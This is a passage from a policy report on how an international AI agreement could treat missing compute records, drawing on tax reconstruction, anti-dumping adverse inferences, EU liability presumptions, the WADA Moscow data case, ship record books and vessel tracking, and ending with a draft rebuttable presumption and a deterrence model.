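Firms that had settled early felt cheated when later settlements had milder terms. Apex Clearing, a broker-dealer, settled in August 2024 on terms that put it under heightened supervision by FINRA. Firms that settled five months later avoided this. Apex asked the SEC for the milder terms, and the SEC refused by two votes to one. The Fifth Circuit upheld the refusal in *Apex Clearing Corporation v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026) because a better deal for someone else was not a changed circumstance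 that justified reopening a settlement. That may be sound law, but rival states would hardly accept a system in which the consequence of a missing log depended on who ran the inspectorate that year.

The size of a fine should also be compared with what an operator could gain from losing a record. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, a run of 10^25 FLOP on H100 chips costs about $14 million. A fine of $125 million is nine times that amount, while a fine of $500,000 adds less than 4% to the cost. Since the finished model could be worth far more than either fine, some operators would accept even the larger one to keep a run secret.

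### Estimating income from bank deposits

A fine does not supply the missing figure, and a tax office needs an income figure to calculate the tax. When a taxpayer has not kept adequate books, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) may use any method that clearly reflects the taxpayer's income. One of the most common is to add up all deposits into the taxpayer's bank accounts, then subtract redeposits and transfers between accounts. According to the D.C. Circuit (2020), a federal appeals court, the result is presumptive evidence of income, and the taxpayer has to show that any given deposit came from a nontaxable source.

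In January 2026 the U.S. Tax Court applied this method to a professional tax preparer. An IRS agent reviewed the accounts he and his wife held and found unreported receipts of $72,130 for 2020 and $93,614 for 2021. The couple said the deposits were charitable donations that they had passed on to others, but they had no records from the time to support this. The court found them liable for the tax and penalties, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tax Court Upholds IRS Ruling, Finds Couple Liable for Unreported Income, Penalties* (2026).

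Before the burden passed to the couple, the IRS had to connect them with an activity that produced income (Current Federal Tax Developments' *The Perils of Commingling*). The IRS must also allow for any nontaxable deposits it already knows about (Freeman Law's *Chapin v. Commissioner* (2026)). If a taxpayer shows that the IRS counted nontaxable deposits as income, the burden can move back to the IRS, which then has to correct its estimate (Current Federal Tax Developments' *Accounting Method Failures and Income Reconstruction* (2025)). In October 2025, for example, the Tax Court let the IRS estimate a hospice company's income from bank deposits but allowed some adjustments to the figure (Bloomberg Law's *Tax Court Allowed Adjustments to IRS Bank Deposits Analysis* (2025)).

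Poor records can also keep the burden of proof on the taxpayer. The burden on a disputed fact can move to the IRS, but only if the taxpayer offers credible evidence, cooperates and has kept all the records the law requires (Current Federal Tax Developments' *Unpacking the Substantiation and Alter-Ego Hurdles in Hank Risan v. Commissioner*). A taxpayer without books therefore has to disprove the estimate that replaces them.

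An AI inspectorate could divide the burden in much the same way. The operator would have to explain any chip-hours left unaccounted for. If the operator then proved that the inspectorate had counted 5,000 broken chips as active, the inspectorate would have to recalculate before relying on the figure again.

### Estimates from ratios and missing goods

Bank deposits are a poor guide to the sales of a business that does not bank its cash. Tax offices can instead start from something they can measure and apply a ratio. If a bar bought $100,000 of drinks and similar bars add a mark-up of 200%, its sales were probably about $300,000. An IRS agent used a variant of this method on a restaurant in the U.S. Tax Court's *T.C. Memo. 2026-16* (2026). The owner estimated that customers paid 10% of the revenue in cash, and the agent used the ratio of card sales to cash to estimate the total. When the result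 differed from the receipts the owner had reported for 2015, she summoned his bank records and reviewed the deposits. A shortfall in compute accounts might likewise give an inspectorate a reason to look at better evidence.

Italy has gone further and drawn up official studies of how much businesses in each sector typically earn. In *Fontana v Agenzia delle Entrate* (2018), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, the tax office had estimated a woman's turnover from the study for accountants and tax consultants. She argued that the study did not fit her because she was mainly a human resources adviser. The court held that EU law permits such estimates only if they are proportionate and respect the neutrality of value added tax, which includes a trader's right to deduct tax already paid on purchases. Under the Italian rules, an expert commission reviews each study before publication,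 and the tax office must invite the taxpayer to a meeting before it sends an assessment.

Data center operators would have the same complaint as Ms Fontana if an inspectorate filled gaps in their records with an industry average. A site that serves customers could be assigned the utilisation rate of a site built for training. An agreement could adopt both Italian safeguards by having experts review the standard figures before anyone needs them and letting the operator respond before a figure enters the accounts.

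The closest parallel to missing chip-hours is a Bulgarian tax case. Maya Marinova, a trader, had received goods that were no longer in her warehouse, and she had not recorded the documents for them. The EU court ruled that national law may let the tax office presume she had sold the goods and calculate the taxable amount from the information it has (TaxLive's *Maya Marinova*). The tax office did not have to find a buyer. With missing chip-hours, too, the quantity received is known but the accounts don't record where the hours went. The presumption would be weaker, though, because a trader's missing goods have usually been sold, while missing chip-hours could have gone to training or customers, or gone unused.

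### Expenses that nobody can prove

An estimate of income can be unfair if it allows nothing for costs. George M. Cohan, a Broadway entertainer, spent heavily on travel and entertaining but kept no accounts. The Board of Tax Appeals refused him any deduction because it could not tell how much he had spent. A federal appeals court disagreed in 1930. In the opinion, reproduced by WCG, Judge Learned Hand accepted that the exact sum was unknowable but thought it inconsistent for the Board to allow nothing after finding that Cohan had spent something. He said the Board should approximate the amount and could weigh doubts heavily against a taxpayer "whose inexactitude is of his own making".

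Taxpayers cannot count on the Cohan rule, which the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *2015 Annual Report to Congress* describes as one of "indulgence". The Tax Adviser notes that Congress later required proof for travel, entertainment and business gifts, so Cohan himself would lose today, and that courts have refused to apply the rule in many other cases.

Suppose a site with 100,000 H100s loses all records for one day, and the formula gives 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The site clearly served customers that day, since millions would have noticed an outage, but the operator cannot show how many chips this took. Following Cohan, the inspectorate might credit a quarter of the chips, a deliberately low estimate, and leave about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in the accounts. This is fairer than crediting nothing, but it gives an operator that used only a tenth of its chips to serve customers a reason to lose the records.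 The later American rule suggests a limit on such estimates. An agreement could allow them for work that is hard to document and refuse them for work, such as serving customers, that an honest operator can easily prove from hashes or billing data.

### Unfavourable facts in anti-dumping cases

Trade authorities have a problem much like the inspectorate's, because the records they need are in another country and belong to someone with an interest in hiding them. Dumping means exporting goods at less than their normal value, which is usually their price at home. The importing country may add a duty of up to the difference between the two, known as the dumping margin. To calculate the margin, it needs the exporter's sales and cost records. It cannot seize them abroad, so it sends the exporter a questionnaire.

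Under section 1677e of title 19 of the U.S. Code, the Department of Commerce deals with missing information in two steps. It may first use "facts otherwise available" when necessary information is missing, or when an exporter withholds it, misses a deadline, significantly impedes the case or supplies data that officials cannot verify. If an answer is deficient, Commerce must promptly tell the exporter and, where practicable, let it correct the problem. At this stage the replacement facts are supposed to be neutral. Commerce may choose facts that count against the exporter only if it also finds that the exporter did not cooperate to the best of its ability. It can take them from the American industry's petition, earlier findings in the case or anything else on file.

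The second step does not require bad faith. In *Nippon Steel v. United States* (2003), the federal appeals court for trade cases held that the standard allows for mistakes but not for carelessness or inadequate record-keeping. An exporter that cannot answer because it kept poor records may therefore face the same treatment as one that refused to answer.

In *Gallant Ocean v. United States* (2010), a Thai exporter of frozen shrimp did not answer Commerce's questionnaire. Commerce gave it a margin of 57.64%, derived from the American industry's petition. In the same review, exporters whose margins were calculated from their own data received between 2.58% and 10.75%. On a shipment worth $1 million, the importer would have owed $576,400 instead of at most $107,500. The appeals court rejected the rate. It accepted that an uncooperative exporter should receive a higher rate than a cooperative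 one, but wanted the rate to have some basis in commercial reality.

Critics argue that rates like this are punishments presented as measurements. The same appeals court had given that view some support in *De Cecco* (2000), a case about Italian pasta, where it described the proper rate as a reasonably accurate estimate of the exporter's actual margin, with an increase built in to deter silence. Defenders of harsh rates argue that an accurate average would encourage the worst offenders to stay silent. An exporter that was really dumping at 30% would never answer a questionnaire if the rate for silence were only 10.75%.

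Congress sided with deterrence in amendments it passed in 2015, which let Commerce use the highest margin from any stage of the same proceeding. Commerce no longer has to estimate what the margin would have been if the exporter had cooperated, or show that the rate reflects the exporter's "commercial reality". It must still check second-hand information against independent sources where practicable, except when it reuses a margin from an earlier stage of the proceeding. Gallant Ocean might well lose its case under these rules.

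International rules are more cautious. Article 6.8 of the World Trade Organization's Anti-Dumping Agreement also lets authorities use the facts available when a party refuses access to necessary information, fails to provide it within a reasonable period or significantly impedes an investigation. Under Annex II, however, the authority should specify early what information it needs and warn the exporter of the consequences of not providing it. If the authority rejects evidence, it should give its reasons and let the exporter explain. It should not discard imperfect information from a party that did its best, and it should treat second-hand sources with "special circumspection". A party that withholds information may still get a less favourable result than if it had cooperated.

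The two sets of rules led to opposite results in a dispute over Japanese steel. Commerce asked Nippon Steel for a factor to convert one measure of weight into another. The company first said it could not provide one, then found the data and submitted it after the deadline. Commerce refused to use it and drew an adverse inference. In 2001 the WTO's Appellate Body found that the United States had broken Article 6.8, because Commerce had rejected the figure only for being late, without considering whether the delay was reasonable. Two years later, in the *Nippon Steel* judgment mentioned above, the American court upheld the same inference under American law.

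In the same investigation, Commerce wanted sales data from a Californian company that Kawasaki Steel half owned, but that company had joined the request for duties and would not cooperate. Commerce drew an adverse inference against Kawasaki, whose margin came to 67.14%, compared with 19.65% for Nippon Steel and 17.86% for NKK, a third producer. The missing data may not explain the whole difference. The Appellate Body found this adverse inference unlawful too. A data center operator would be in Kawasaki's position if a cloud customer lost its training transcript or refused to hand it over, and it would matter a great deal whether the operator could compel the customer.

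### A defect that courts presume

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), missing evidence leads to a legal conclusion instead of a number. The directive covers software, including AI systems. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

A claimant must normally prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Under Article 9, a claimant who has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The court limits the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. If the maker fails to disclose the evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective, though the maker may rebut this presumption.

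The presumption covers only the defect. A patient who sues the maker of a diagnostic program and never receives its test records would still have to prove the injury and, ordinarily, its cause. Article 10 separately presumes causation when the damage is typical of the defect. It also helps claimants who face excessive difficulty because of technical complexity, if they can show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

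No court can yet have decided a case about a product under these articles, but a judgment on the previous directive shows why legislators had to write the presumptions into law. In *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), a French family blamed a hepatitis B vaccine for a man's multiple sclerosis, although medical research neither proved nor excluded a link. The EU court allowed judges to infer a defect case by case from serious, specific and consistent evidence, such as the short time between the injection and the first symptoms. But it did not allow a rule under which certain facts would always establish causation, because the old directive left the burden of proof on the claimant.

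The duty to disclose covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a company that deleted its logs before anyone sued might have nothing to disclose, and the presumption might never apply. The proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 came closer to closing this gap. Its Article 3 would have let courts order providers and users of high-risk AI systems to preserve evidence as well as disclose it. If a defendant disobeyed either order, the court would have presumed the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove, though the defendant could have rebutted this presumption too. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement.

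Even the withdrawn version depended on an order to preserve the evidence, so it would not have helped with logs that no longer existed. A presumption in an AI agreement would therefore need to be paired with a retention duty. It could also be narrow, like those in both European texts. If a job log were missing, the inspectorate might presume that the chips were used for training, but it would still have to show from the number of chips and the length of the gap that the training could have exceeded the limit.

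### What each method would need between states

The SEC can collect a fine because a firm that refuses to pay may lose its licence, and American courts will enforce the debt. An inspectorate has no such power over a company whose government protects it. If the operator is a state body, a fine from its own government only moves money from one public account to another. States could instead pay deposits into an account in a neutral country, and the inspectorate would draw a fixed amount from it for each breach of the retention duty. The treaty would have to set the amounts, so that a change of leadership could not cut the penalty for a breach from $75 million to $500,000. Wealthy states could still afford to lose the deposit, so this method suits careless record-keeping better than hidden training.

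Reconstruction is mostly arithmetic, so it depends less on a court, but it needs records held by independent third parties. The IRS can summon a taxpayer's bank records without the taxpayer's consent. An inspectorate would need the same right to obtain data from grid companies, chip makers and cloud customers, and each state would have to grant that right in national law. Where the state owns both the data center and the grid company, the electricity bill is not independent evidence, so the inspectorate would also need its own sealed meters. A small technical panel could settle many of the remaining disputes over individual deductions, because the question is usually how many chips were doing what, rather than whether anyone is guilty.

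Anti-dumping law works across borders without a common tax office because the importing country collects the duty at its own border and does not need the exporter's government to help. States that make AI chips or buy cloud services could use similar leverage, for instance by suspending chip exports to an operator until it accounts for a gap in its records, but states with nothing to withhold could not. A rival would also be choosing the adverse facts and would be tempted to choose the worst, so the agreement would need conditions like those in Annex II and a ceiling on the figure. It would also need a review body. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges, so a losing party can now leave a dispute unresolved by appealing. An AI agreement would have to fill vacancies by a method that no single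 party can block, such as drawing names from a list agreed in advance.

A presumption can be applied without control of a border or a bank account, but someone has to decide whether the operator has rebutted it. The evidence would often be secret, so the people deciding would have to examine it on the operator's premises or in a secure facility. They might also split evenly, particularly if rival states each appoint half of them, so the agreement has to state what happens in a tie. If the presumption stands unless a majority accepts the operator's evidence, a tie goes against the operator. If it lapses unless a majority confirms it, the operator can escape it with only the votes of its own side's appointees. Trade law faced the same choice. Before 1995 a losing state could block a ruling against it, whereas the WTO adopts a panel's report unless a party appeals or every member, including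 the winner, agrees to reject it.

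## International regimes with fixed consequences for missing data

Anti-doping rules in international sport come closer than trade law to what an AI agreement would need. Since 2018 a standard has listed consequences for national bodies that break the rules, and in 2020 a tribunal applied it in a case about an edited laboratory database. Shipping and fishing rules are more modest, but they work without a tribunal that every state accepts.

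### The duty to hand over the Moscow data

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) found that Russia had run a scheme from at least 2011 to 2015 to hide doping. If a first test at the Moscow laboratory suggested a banned substance, officials could order the staff to "save" the athlete. The staff then reported the sample as negative and falsified the result in the laboratory's database. WADA wanted the database and the raw measurements so that it could bring cases against individual athletes. According to WADA (2021), Russian authorities refused for years to hand them over, saying that a criminal investigation had sealed them.

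In September 2018 WADA readmitted RUSADA, Russia's national anti-doping agency, on condition that it and the sports ministry "procure" an authentic copy of the data by 31 December. WADA told both that it considered this requirement critical, the most serious category in its compliance standard.

A state investigative agency, not the Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA), controlled the laboratory, and RUSADA later argued that it could not answer for other people's actions. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) rejected this defence in *CAS 2020/O/6689 World Anti-Doping Agency v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency* (2020). The panel held that a body can promise a result that depends on others, and that the system would be "toothless" if a body could escape responsibility by blaming its government. In an AI agreement, a state would likewise have to answer for logs that a company, a ministry or its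 own police had deleted.

The compliance standard took effect in April 2018 and did not apply to earlier conduct, so WADA could not use it against the doping scheme, only against the later failure to deliver the data. An AI agreement could likewise punish an operator for falsifying a training run's records after the agreement took effect, even if the run itself happened too early to be punished.

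### Comparing the copies

RUSADA and the ministry missed the deadline. A WADA team had travelled to Moscow in December to copy the data, but the two sides could not agree on access. WADA's experts copied more than 23 terabytes between 10 and 17 January 2019. A whistle-blower had already given WADA an extract of the data in October 2017, covering January 2012 to August 2015. Hundreds of suspicious results in that extract were missing from the 2019 copy, according to a WADA statement published by Sports Integrity Initiative (2019).

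RUSADA objected that it could not verify the extract, since WADA had withheld some of the files to protect a confidential witness. The panel therefore looked first for changes that the 2019 data revealed by itself, and found many:

- On 17 December 2018, the day WADA's technical team travelled to Moscow, someone set the system's clock back to 2015, deleted at least 450 backups and overwrote the free space on the disk so that nobody could recover what had been there.
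- On 8 January 2019, someone replaced the database with an older version and made it look as though that version had been in place since May 2015. When resetting the clock, they confused the day with the month and set it to 1 August.
- On 16 January, with WADA's visit still under way, someone overwrote the free space on another server.

RUSADA accepted that the laboratory's system administrator had carried out the operations WADA identified, but described them as maintenance. Russian experts said he had deleted the backups to free disk space. WADA's experts found that about 93% of the disk was already free. The administrator did not appear at the hearing, and the panel gave his written statement very little weight.

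Messages between laboratory staff were the most striking evidence. In the 2019 copy, three messages differed from the whistle-blower's extract, ten were new and 25 were missing. The changes made it look as if the laboratory's former director, who had exposed the scheme, had been extorting money from athletes. WADA's experts recovered deleted fragments from the 2019 data that contained the original text of the three altered messages. This text matched the extract, so the panel was willing to rely on the extract for the other 35 messages.

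In October 2019 Russia supplied more data to support its explanation. WADA's experts concluded that someone had altered this data too, only days before Russia handed it over. An AI inspectorate should expect altered evidence from an operator trying to rebut a presumption, and should give much more weight to evidence whose hash it received before the dispute began.

WADA could have avoided depending on a whistle-blower by comparing hashes, but only if it had held them before someone removed some of the results in 2016 or 2017. The duty to deliver the data did not yet exist at that time. The parties to an AI agreement could therefore exchange hashes of their existing records when they sign it, without waiting for it to enter into force.

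WADA had to prove only, on the balance of probabilities, that the data were not authentic. The panel did not strictly need to decide whether the changes affected any doping results, though it accepted that they did. In the data for one 2013 sample, for example, someone had lowered a suspicious testosterone ratio to a normal level.

### Four years proposed, two imposed

The compliance standard set starting-point sanctions for breaking a critical requirement. These included the loss of seats on sports bodies for at least a year, exclusion from at least the next Olympic Games, Paralympic Games or world championships, and, in aggravated cases, a fine. In December 2019 WADA's executive committee proposed longer and broader sanctions. RUSADA disputed them, which sent the case to the tribunal.

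| Measure | WADA's proposal | The panel's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Four years | Two years |
| Events | Olympics, Paralympics, Youth Olympics, world championships and other major multi-sport events | Olympics, Paralympics and world championships |
| Russian athletes | Neutral, and only if they prove they are not implicated | Neutral, unless individually suspended |
| "Russia" on uniforms | Not allowed | Allowed if "neutral athlete" is equally prominent |
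| Flag and anthem | Not allowed | Not allowed, except for spectators' flags and a few official uses |
| Hosting events | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Fine | 10% of RUSADA's 2019 income or $100,000, whichever is lower | The same |

The panel agreed that the breach "could hardly be more serious" and that the standard permitted a four-year term, but it halved the term to two years, citing the shorter standard periods and the need for proportionality. WADA complained that the panel had not fully explained its reasons. Because the pandemic had moved the Tokyo Games to 2021, two years still covered one summer and one winter Games, which was all WADA had meant to cover. The reduction mainly spared Russia restrictions at the 2023 and 2024 world championships.

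The published list gave the panel a legal basis and made the outcome roughly predictable, but it did not fix the result. The panel could impose less than WADA requested but not more, which gives an accuser a reason to ask for too much. To make outcomes predictable, an AI agreement would have to limit how far its tribunal could depart from the listed consequences.

The fine was the least important measure. WADA had spent $1.27 million on its investigation by September 2019, more than twelve times the maximum fine. The panel made repaying that sum a condition of RUSADA's reinstatement.

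RUSADA (2021) strongly disagreed with the findings but did not challenge the award, and the measures ran until December 2022. The panel also ordered RUSADA to do everything possible to find the authentic data, but RUSADA replied that it had no jurisdiction over them, as Athletics Illustrated reported.

### Athletes whose data had disappeared

WADA's investigators had selected 298 athletes for closer examination. WADA found that data on 145 of them had been altered or was missing, according to TASS, the Russian state news agency. The data on the other 153 led to 47 cases, or about 31%. If the rate among the 145 was the same, about 45 more cases were hidden. The real number could well be higher, since whoever deleted the data had reason to delete the most incriminating results first.

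Under WADA's proposal, athletes could compete only if they showed, among other things, that nobody had manipulated their data. An innocent athlete whose results someone else had deleted could not have met this condition. The panel thought it excessively burdensome to make athletes search 23 terabytes for evidence about themselves, and pointed out that WADA had held the data for some time and could have passed on whatever it contained about individuals. WADA had lacked one or both copies of the data before the 2016 and 2018 Games, when Russian athletes had faced stricter conditions.

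So the missing data counted against the country but not against individual athletes, some of whom probably benefited from the deletions. WADA especially regretted this part of the ruling. Proceedings against individuals continued for years, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport's 2024 award in a biathlete's case, *CAS 2020/A/6834 Svetlana Sleptsova v. International Biathlon Union (IBU)*, again recounts the history of the two copies.

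An AI agreement would have to make a similar distinction between an operator and its customers. If an operator destroys a customer's training records, the presumption should apply to the operator, and the inspectorate should need separate evidence before acting against the customer. Fewer violators would probably escape than in sport, because the operator or state that hides a training run is often the one that benefits from it.

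### Oil record books

Ships produce oily waste, and pumping it into the sea at night is cheaper than treating it or paying a port to take it. A foreign ship that does this on the high seas is mainly the responsibility of its flag state, the country where it is registered, which may be far away and have little interest in pursuing the case.

The MARPOL convention, the main treaty on pollution from ships, requires the crew to record what happens to oily waste in an oil record book. The ship must carry the book, keep it for three years after the last entry and show it to inspectors in the port of any party to the convention, according to *Oil Record Book Part I* (2023), a booklet from Australia's maritime regulator, AMSA. International Registries' *ORB Instructions* says inspectors may copy an entry and make the master certify the copy. The original normally stays on board. The Bahamas Maritime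 Authority's *MARPOL Oil Record Books* (2022) explains that when a ship passes to a new operating company, the old one may take the books but must still keep them for three years.

No outsider holds a complete second copy, so inspectors compare the book with the ship itself. Suppose a ship burns 40 tons of heavy fuel a day, and cleaning the fuel leaves sludge equal to 1.5% of it. After 30 days the ship should have produced 18 tons of sludge. If the book and the tanks account for only 8 tons, the crew has to explain the other 10. Compute accounting works in a similar way and has the same weakness, since the expected amount is an estimate. Alarm logs, port receipts and crew members' photographs of bypass pipes can be more convincing.

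American prosecutors make particular use of the record book because they often cannot charge a foreign crew with a discharge in distant waters, but bringing a false book into an American port is a separate offence. A federal appeals court confirmed this in *United States v. Jho* (2008), which concerned the chief engineer of a foreign-flagged tanker. Courts may award up to half of the fine to people whose information leads to a conviction, which gives badly paid crew members a strong reason to report violations. In 2016 Princess Cruise Lines agreed to pay $40 million after a newly hired engineer reported illegal dumping from one of its ships.

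Prosecutors have to prove in an ordinary criminal trial that the oil record book was false. They do not ask the court to presume a discharge from a gap in the book. The penalties can be enforced because the ship is in port, and American authorities can refuse to let it leave until the owner posts a bond. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Oil Record Book For Ships* (2016) warns that failure to provide the information may lead to restrictions on the ship's operation.

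### Fishing vessels that stop transmitting

Many fishing vessels must carry a sealed device that sends their position by satellite to a monitoring centre ashore. The centre keeps its own copy of each position as it arrives, and can see at once when transmissions stop. The skipper therefore cannot alter positions already sent, but can switch the device off or block its signal.

Under the EU's Implementing Regulation 404/2011, the centre normally received a vessel's position at least every two hours. If the device failed, the master had to report the position by other means every four hours, and once in port the vessel could not leave until the device worked. If the centre received nothing for 12 hours, it had to notify the master or owner. More than three such gaps in a year led to a thorough check of the device, including for tampering.

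None of these steps presumed that the vessel had been fishing illegally. At 10 knots, a vessel could sail 60 nautical miles into a closed area and back in 12 hours, so the rule could be abused. To prove illegal fishing, authorities needed other evidence, such as a patrol's sighting, radar images or a catch that did not fit the declared route. The flag state ran the monitoring centre and took the first decisions, so enforcement depended on its willingness to act against its own fleet.

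An AI agreement could easily adapt the rule that keeps the vessel in port. If a site's logging failed, the operator could finish the jobs already running, under manual reporting, but could not start a new large training run until the inspectorate confirmed the repair. An honest operator that repaired the fault quickly would lose little, and nobody would have to determine what had happened during the gap.

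### What an AI agreement would have to supply

| | Moscow laboratory | Oil record book | Vessel tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who kept the record | The laboratory, under state control | The ship's crew | The flag state's monitoring centre |
| Independent copy | A whistle-blower's extract | None; tanks, alarms and receipts served as checks | None of the missing positions; patrols and radar sometimes |
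| What followed from a gap or falsification | A breach by the national agency | An offence of false record-keeping | A duty to report and repair |
| Who decided | An international tribunal | The port state's courts | The flag state |
| Did the sanction hold | Yes, at half the proposed length | Yes, while the ship or its owner was within reach | As far as the flag state enforced it |

The tribunal in the Moscow case existed before the dispute and had its own rules for appointing members. WADA and RUSADA each nominated one arbitrator, and those two chose a president from a list that CAS had drawn up. Parties challenged all three arbitrators, but the challenges failed. If both sides had needed to agree on the appointments, the case might never have started. RUSADA also complained that CAS did not explain how it compiled its list. The parties to an AI agreement could avoid that complaint by approving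 a list in advance, but the agreement would also need a separate body to rule on challenges within a few weeks.

The tribunal also kept the accuser separate from the judge. WADA investigated and proposed the consequences, but it had to prove its case to the tribunal and lost on several points. An inspectorate that both accused operators and ruled on their defences would struggle to keep the trust of rival states.

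WADA's experts examined the data for eight months before WADA opened formal proceedings in September 2019, so a deletion hold that lapses after four months without a formal dispute would probably be too short for a complicated forgery. The award came 15 months after proceedings opened, which is close to the 16 months allowed for disputes in the illustrative retention period.

The CAS panel acknowledged that it had no power over Russian officials. Its orders bound the other members of the anti-doping system, which controlled the venues, accreditation and uniforms, so the sanction needed their cooperation but not Russia's. An AI agreement could likewise oblige all the other parties to suspend chip exports to the offending state, which would be fairer than leaving the choice to one rival. The panel's rule that only knowing violations counted would protect a party that made a mistake. But suspending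 exports would be a weaker sanction than exclusion from the Olympics, which athletes cannot hold alone, because a state with a million chips can go on training models for years after the others stop selling to it.

Port jurisdiction requires less agreement, since each state acts under its own law when the ship arrives. AI has no exact equivalent, but many developers want to sell access to their models abroad. A state could require them to present a training record first, with its hashes and declared compute, and prosecute a false one even if the training took place elsewhere. The developer would need to have staff or assets within the courts' jurisdiction, or to have posted a bond before entering the market. This could work well for commercial models, but it would not cover a model that a government keeps for its own military, because that model is not sold abroad.

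## How severe the presumption should be

An agreement that sets the consequences of missing records in advance must also decide how severe they are. Violators will delete their logs if the consequences are too light, but if they are too severe, states will stay out of the agreement or leave it after an honest operator's first serious disk failure.

### From a query to a shutdown

The mildest response to a missing record is a query. Baker and colleagues cite arms-control studies that favour a permanent expert commission to handle such queries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require a state to acknowledge a query within 36 hours and answer it within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. The answer may be as simple as the repair record for a broken switch.

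If the answer doesn't settle the matter, inspectors can examine the same chips and dates more closely. In the focused investigation that Baker and colleagues describe, inspectors would temporarily sample more chips, check more of the declared work and interview more staff. This burden gives operators a reason to avoid gaps. Similarly, when a nuclear plant's figures are unclear, inspectors re-establish how much material it holds. The inspectorate could also ask for more information than usual. A compliance test normally needs to release only one bit, a yes or a no. A few kilobytes would be more informative but could leak an algorithm, and letting inspectors read the operator's code would give up its confidentiality.

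A substitute value adds the presumed FLOP to the operator's account without implying a violation, so it hurts only an operator close to a limit. A rebuttable presumption of violation is more severe, because the operator must show what its chips did. A conclusive presumption leaves it no defence. Under the draft treaty, unauthorised training above its limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", and the treaty provides no way to rebut that presumption about motive. But the rule applies only once someone has shown that the training took place. A conclusive presumption based on a gap in the records would have to assume the training as well.

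The inspectorate could also order the operator to switch off its chips during the investigation. Baker and colleagues reserve such a pause for extreme cases. The draft treaty would require one whenever its technical body judged that the available methods could not give sufficient assurance, and inspectors would check that the chips stayed off. At $2 per chip-hour, a site with 100,000 chips would lose $4.8 million a day in chip time alone. A pause is most useful while records are still missing, because it could stop a hidden run that was still going. If the run had finished during the gap, the operator would already have the model.

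| Consequence | What the inspectorate has to establish | What the operator has to do | Cost to an innocent operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | A required record is missing | Explain why | Staff time |
| Focused inspection | The explanation is inadequate | Admit inspectors and supply samples | Disruption and some risk to secrets |
| Substitute value | The number of chips and the length of the gap | Supply evidence if it wants a lower figure | Less room for declared training |
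| Rebuttable presumption of violation | The gap could hold a forbidden run | Show what the chips did | The full penalty, if the evidence is lost too |
| Conclusive presumption of violation | The gap could hold a forbidden run | Nothing it does can help | The full penalty |
| Precautionary pause | A forbidden run may still be going on | Switch the chips off | Millions of dollars a day at a large site |

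### Drafting a rebuttable presumption

The table below illustrates one possible rule for a training limit of 10^25 FLOP. No existing agreement or proposal contains this rule.

| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | At 50% utilisation, the chips could have performed 10^25 FLOP during the gap; independent evidence shows that they were working; and the operator has not explained the gap |
| Fact presumed | The chips spent the gap on a training run above the limit |
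| Evidence that rebuts it | Meter readings, checkpoints, network-tap hashes or customers' copies that leave less than 10^25 FLOP unexplained |
| Standard of proof | More likely than not, for both sides |
| Deadline | 5 days for an explanation, 60 days for evidence, 6 months for a decision |
| Who decides | Five people from a list that all parties approved in advance |

At the site with 100,000 H100s, a gap would have to last about 56 hours to trigger the presumption. The rule assumes 50% utilisation, higher than the 40% used for ordinary accounts, because a violator would probably use its best code. If the trigger assumed 40%, an operator that reached 50% could use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for training during a gap that counted as only 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

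American courts have had to decide whether a party must offer circumstantial evidence of what a lost item contained before a judge tells the jury that it may count the loss against the other side (Dropkin 2002). This requirement can prevent the loss of an unimportant file from deciding a case, but it could also let a party protect itself by destroying all the evidence. An AI agreement could accept a sealed meter reading well above idle power as sufficient evidence, and drop the requirement if the meter readings were missing too.

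The presumed fact should be narrow. The rule in the table covers only what the chips did, and leaves open who ordered the run, what the model was for and whether the operator's government knew. Alabama allows a broader presumption. According to White and Williams' *Remedies for Spoliation* (2020), someone there who loses evidence needed for another person's lawsuit can face a rebuttable presumption that the plaintiff would otherwise have won. The equivalent here would be to presume that the operator had lost the whole dispute.

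The operator should also be asked a question it can answer. Harack and colleagues explain that it is often straightforward to show that something exists, but it can take a great deal of evidence to show that it does not. An operator can hardly prove that it trained no secret model, but it can often prove what its chips were doing. Repair tickets alone should not be enough, because they are easy to fabricate. The draft treaty treats broken and surplus chips as working until its technical body has certified their destruction. That would be too strict for a chip that failed for an afternoon, since a sealed meter could confirm the failure.

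The standard of proof determines how useful the right of rebuttal is. The presumption would be conclusive in practice if the operator had to remove all reasonable doubt, and almost every violator could rebut it if any plausible story were enough.

The draft treaty's five-day deadline allows time for an explanation but not for a technical test. A trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s would need about four days to rerun one sampled hour of the whole site's work, and nearly two weeks to rerun three. The inspectorate should extend the deadline if its own tests cause the delay.

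Under the draft treaty, an Executive Council makes decisions by consensus, and its initial members are the United States and China. A finding against either country would therefore seem to need that country's consent. Under the illustrative rule, each side would nominate two members of the panel, and those four would choose a chair, or draw one by lot if they could not agree. If a member withdrew and the panel split evenly, the accusation could lapse while the presumed FLOP stayed in the operator's account, leaving it less room for training.

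### A model of deletion and membership

A simple model shows when a penalty can deter deletion without driving honest members away. Its numbers are invented, and its units could stand for money, lost chip imports or anything else the parties value.

Let P be the penalty for a proven violation, and d the chance that complete records would expose one. A violator that keeps its records expects to lose d × P. If it deletes them, it pays the gap penalty g. Deletion does not pay if

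g ≥ d × P

An honest member has a chance e of losing records by accident in a given year, and a chance r of rebutting the presumption if that happens. Let B be the yearly benefit of membership, which includes the restraint of rivals and access to chips. The member stays only if its expected penalty does not exceed that benefit:

e × (1 − r) × g ≤ B

Suppose d = 0.8, P = 100 and B = 5. The gap penalty must then be at least 80. If honest members have a 10% chance of an accident and no way to rebut the presumption, they will accept a penalty of at most 50, so no penalty meets both conditions. If they can rebut the presumption 60% of the time, they will accept up to 125, and any penalty from 80 to 125 works.

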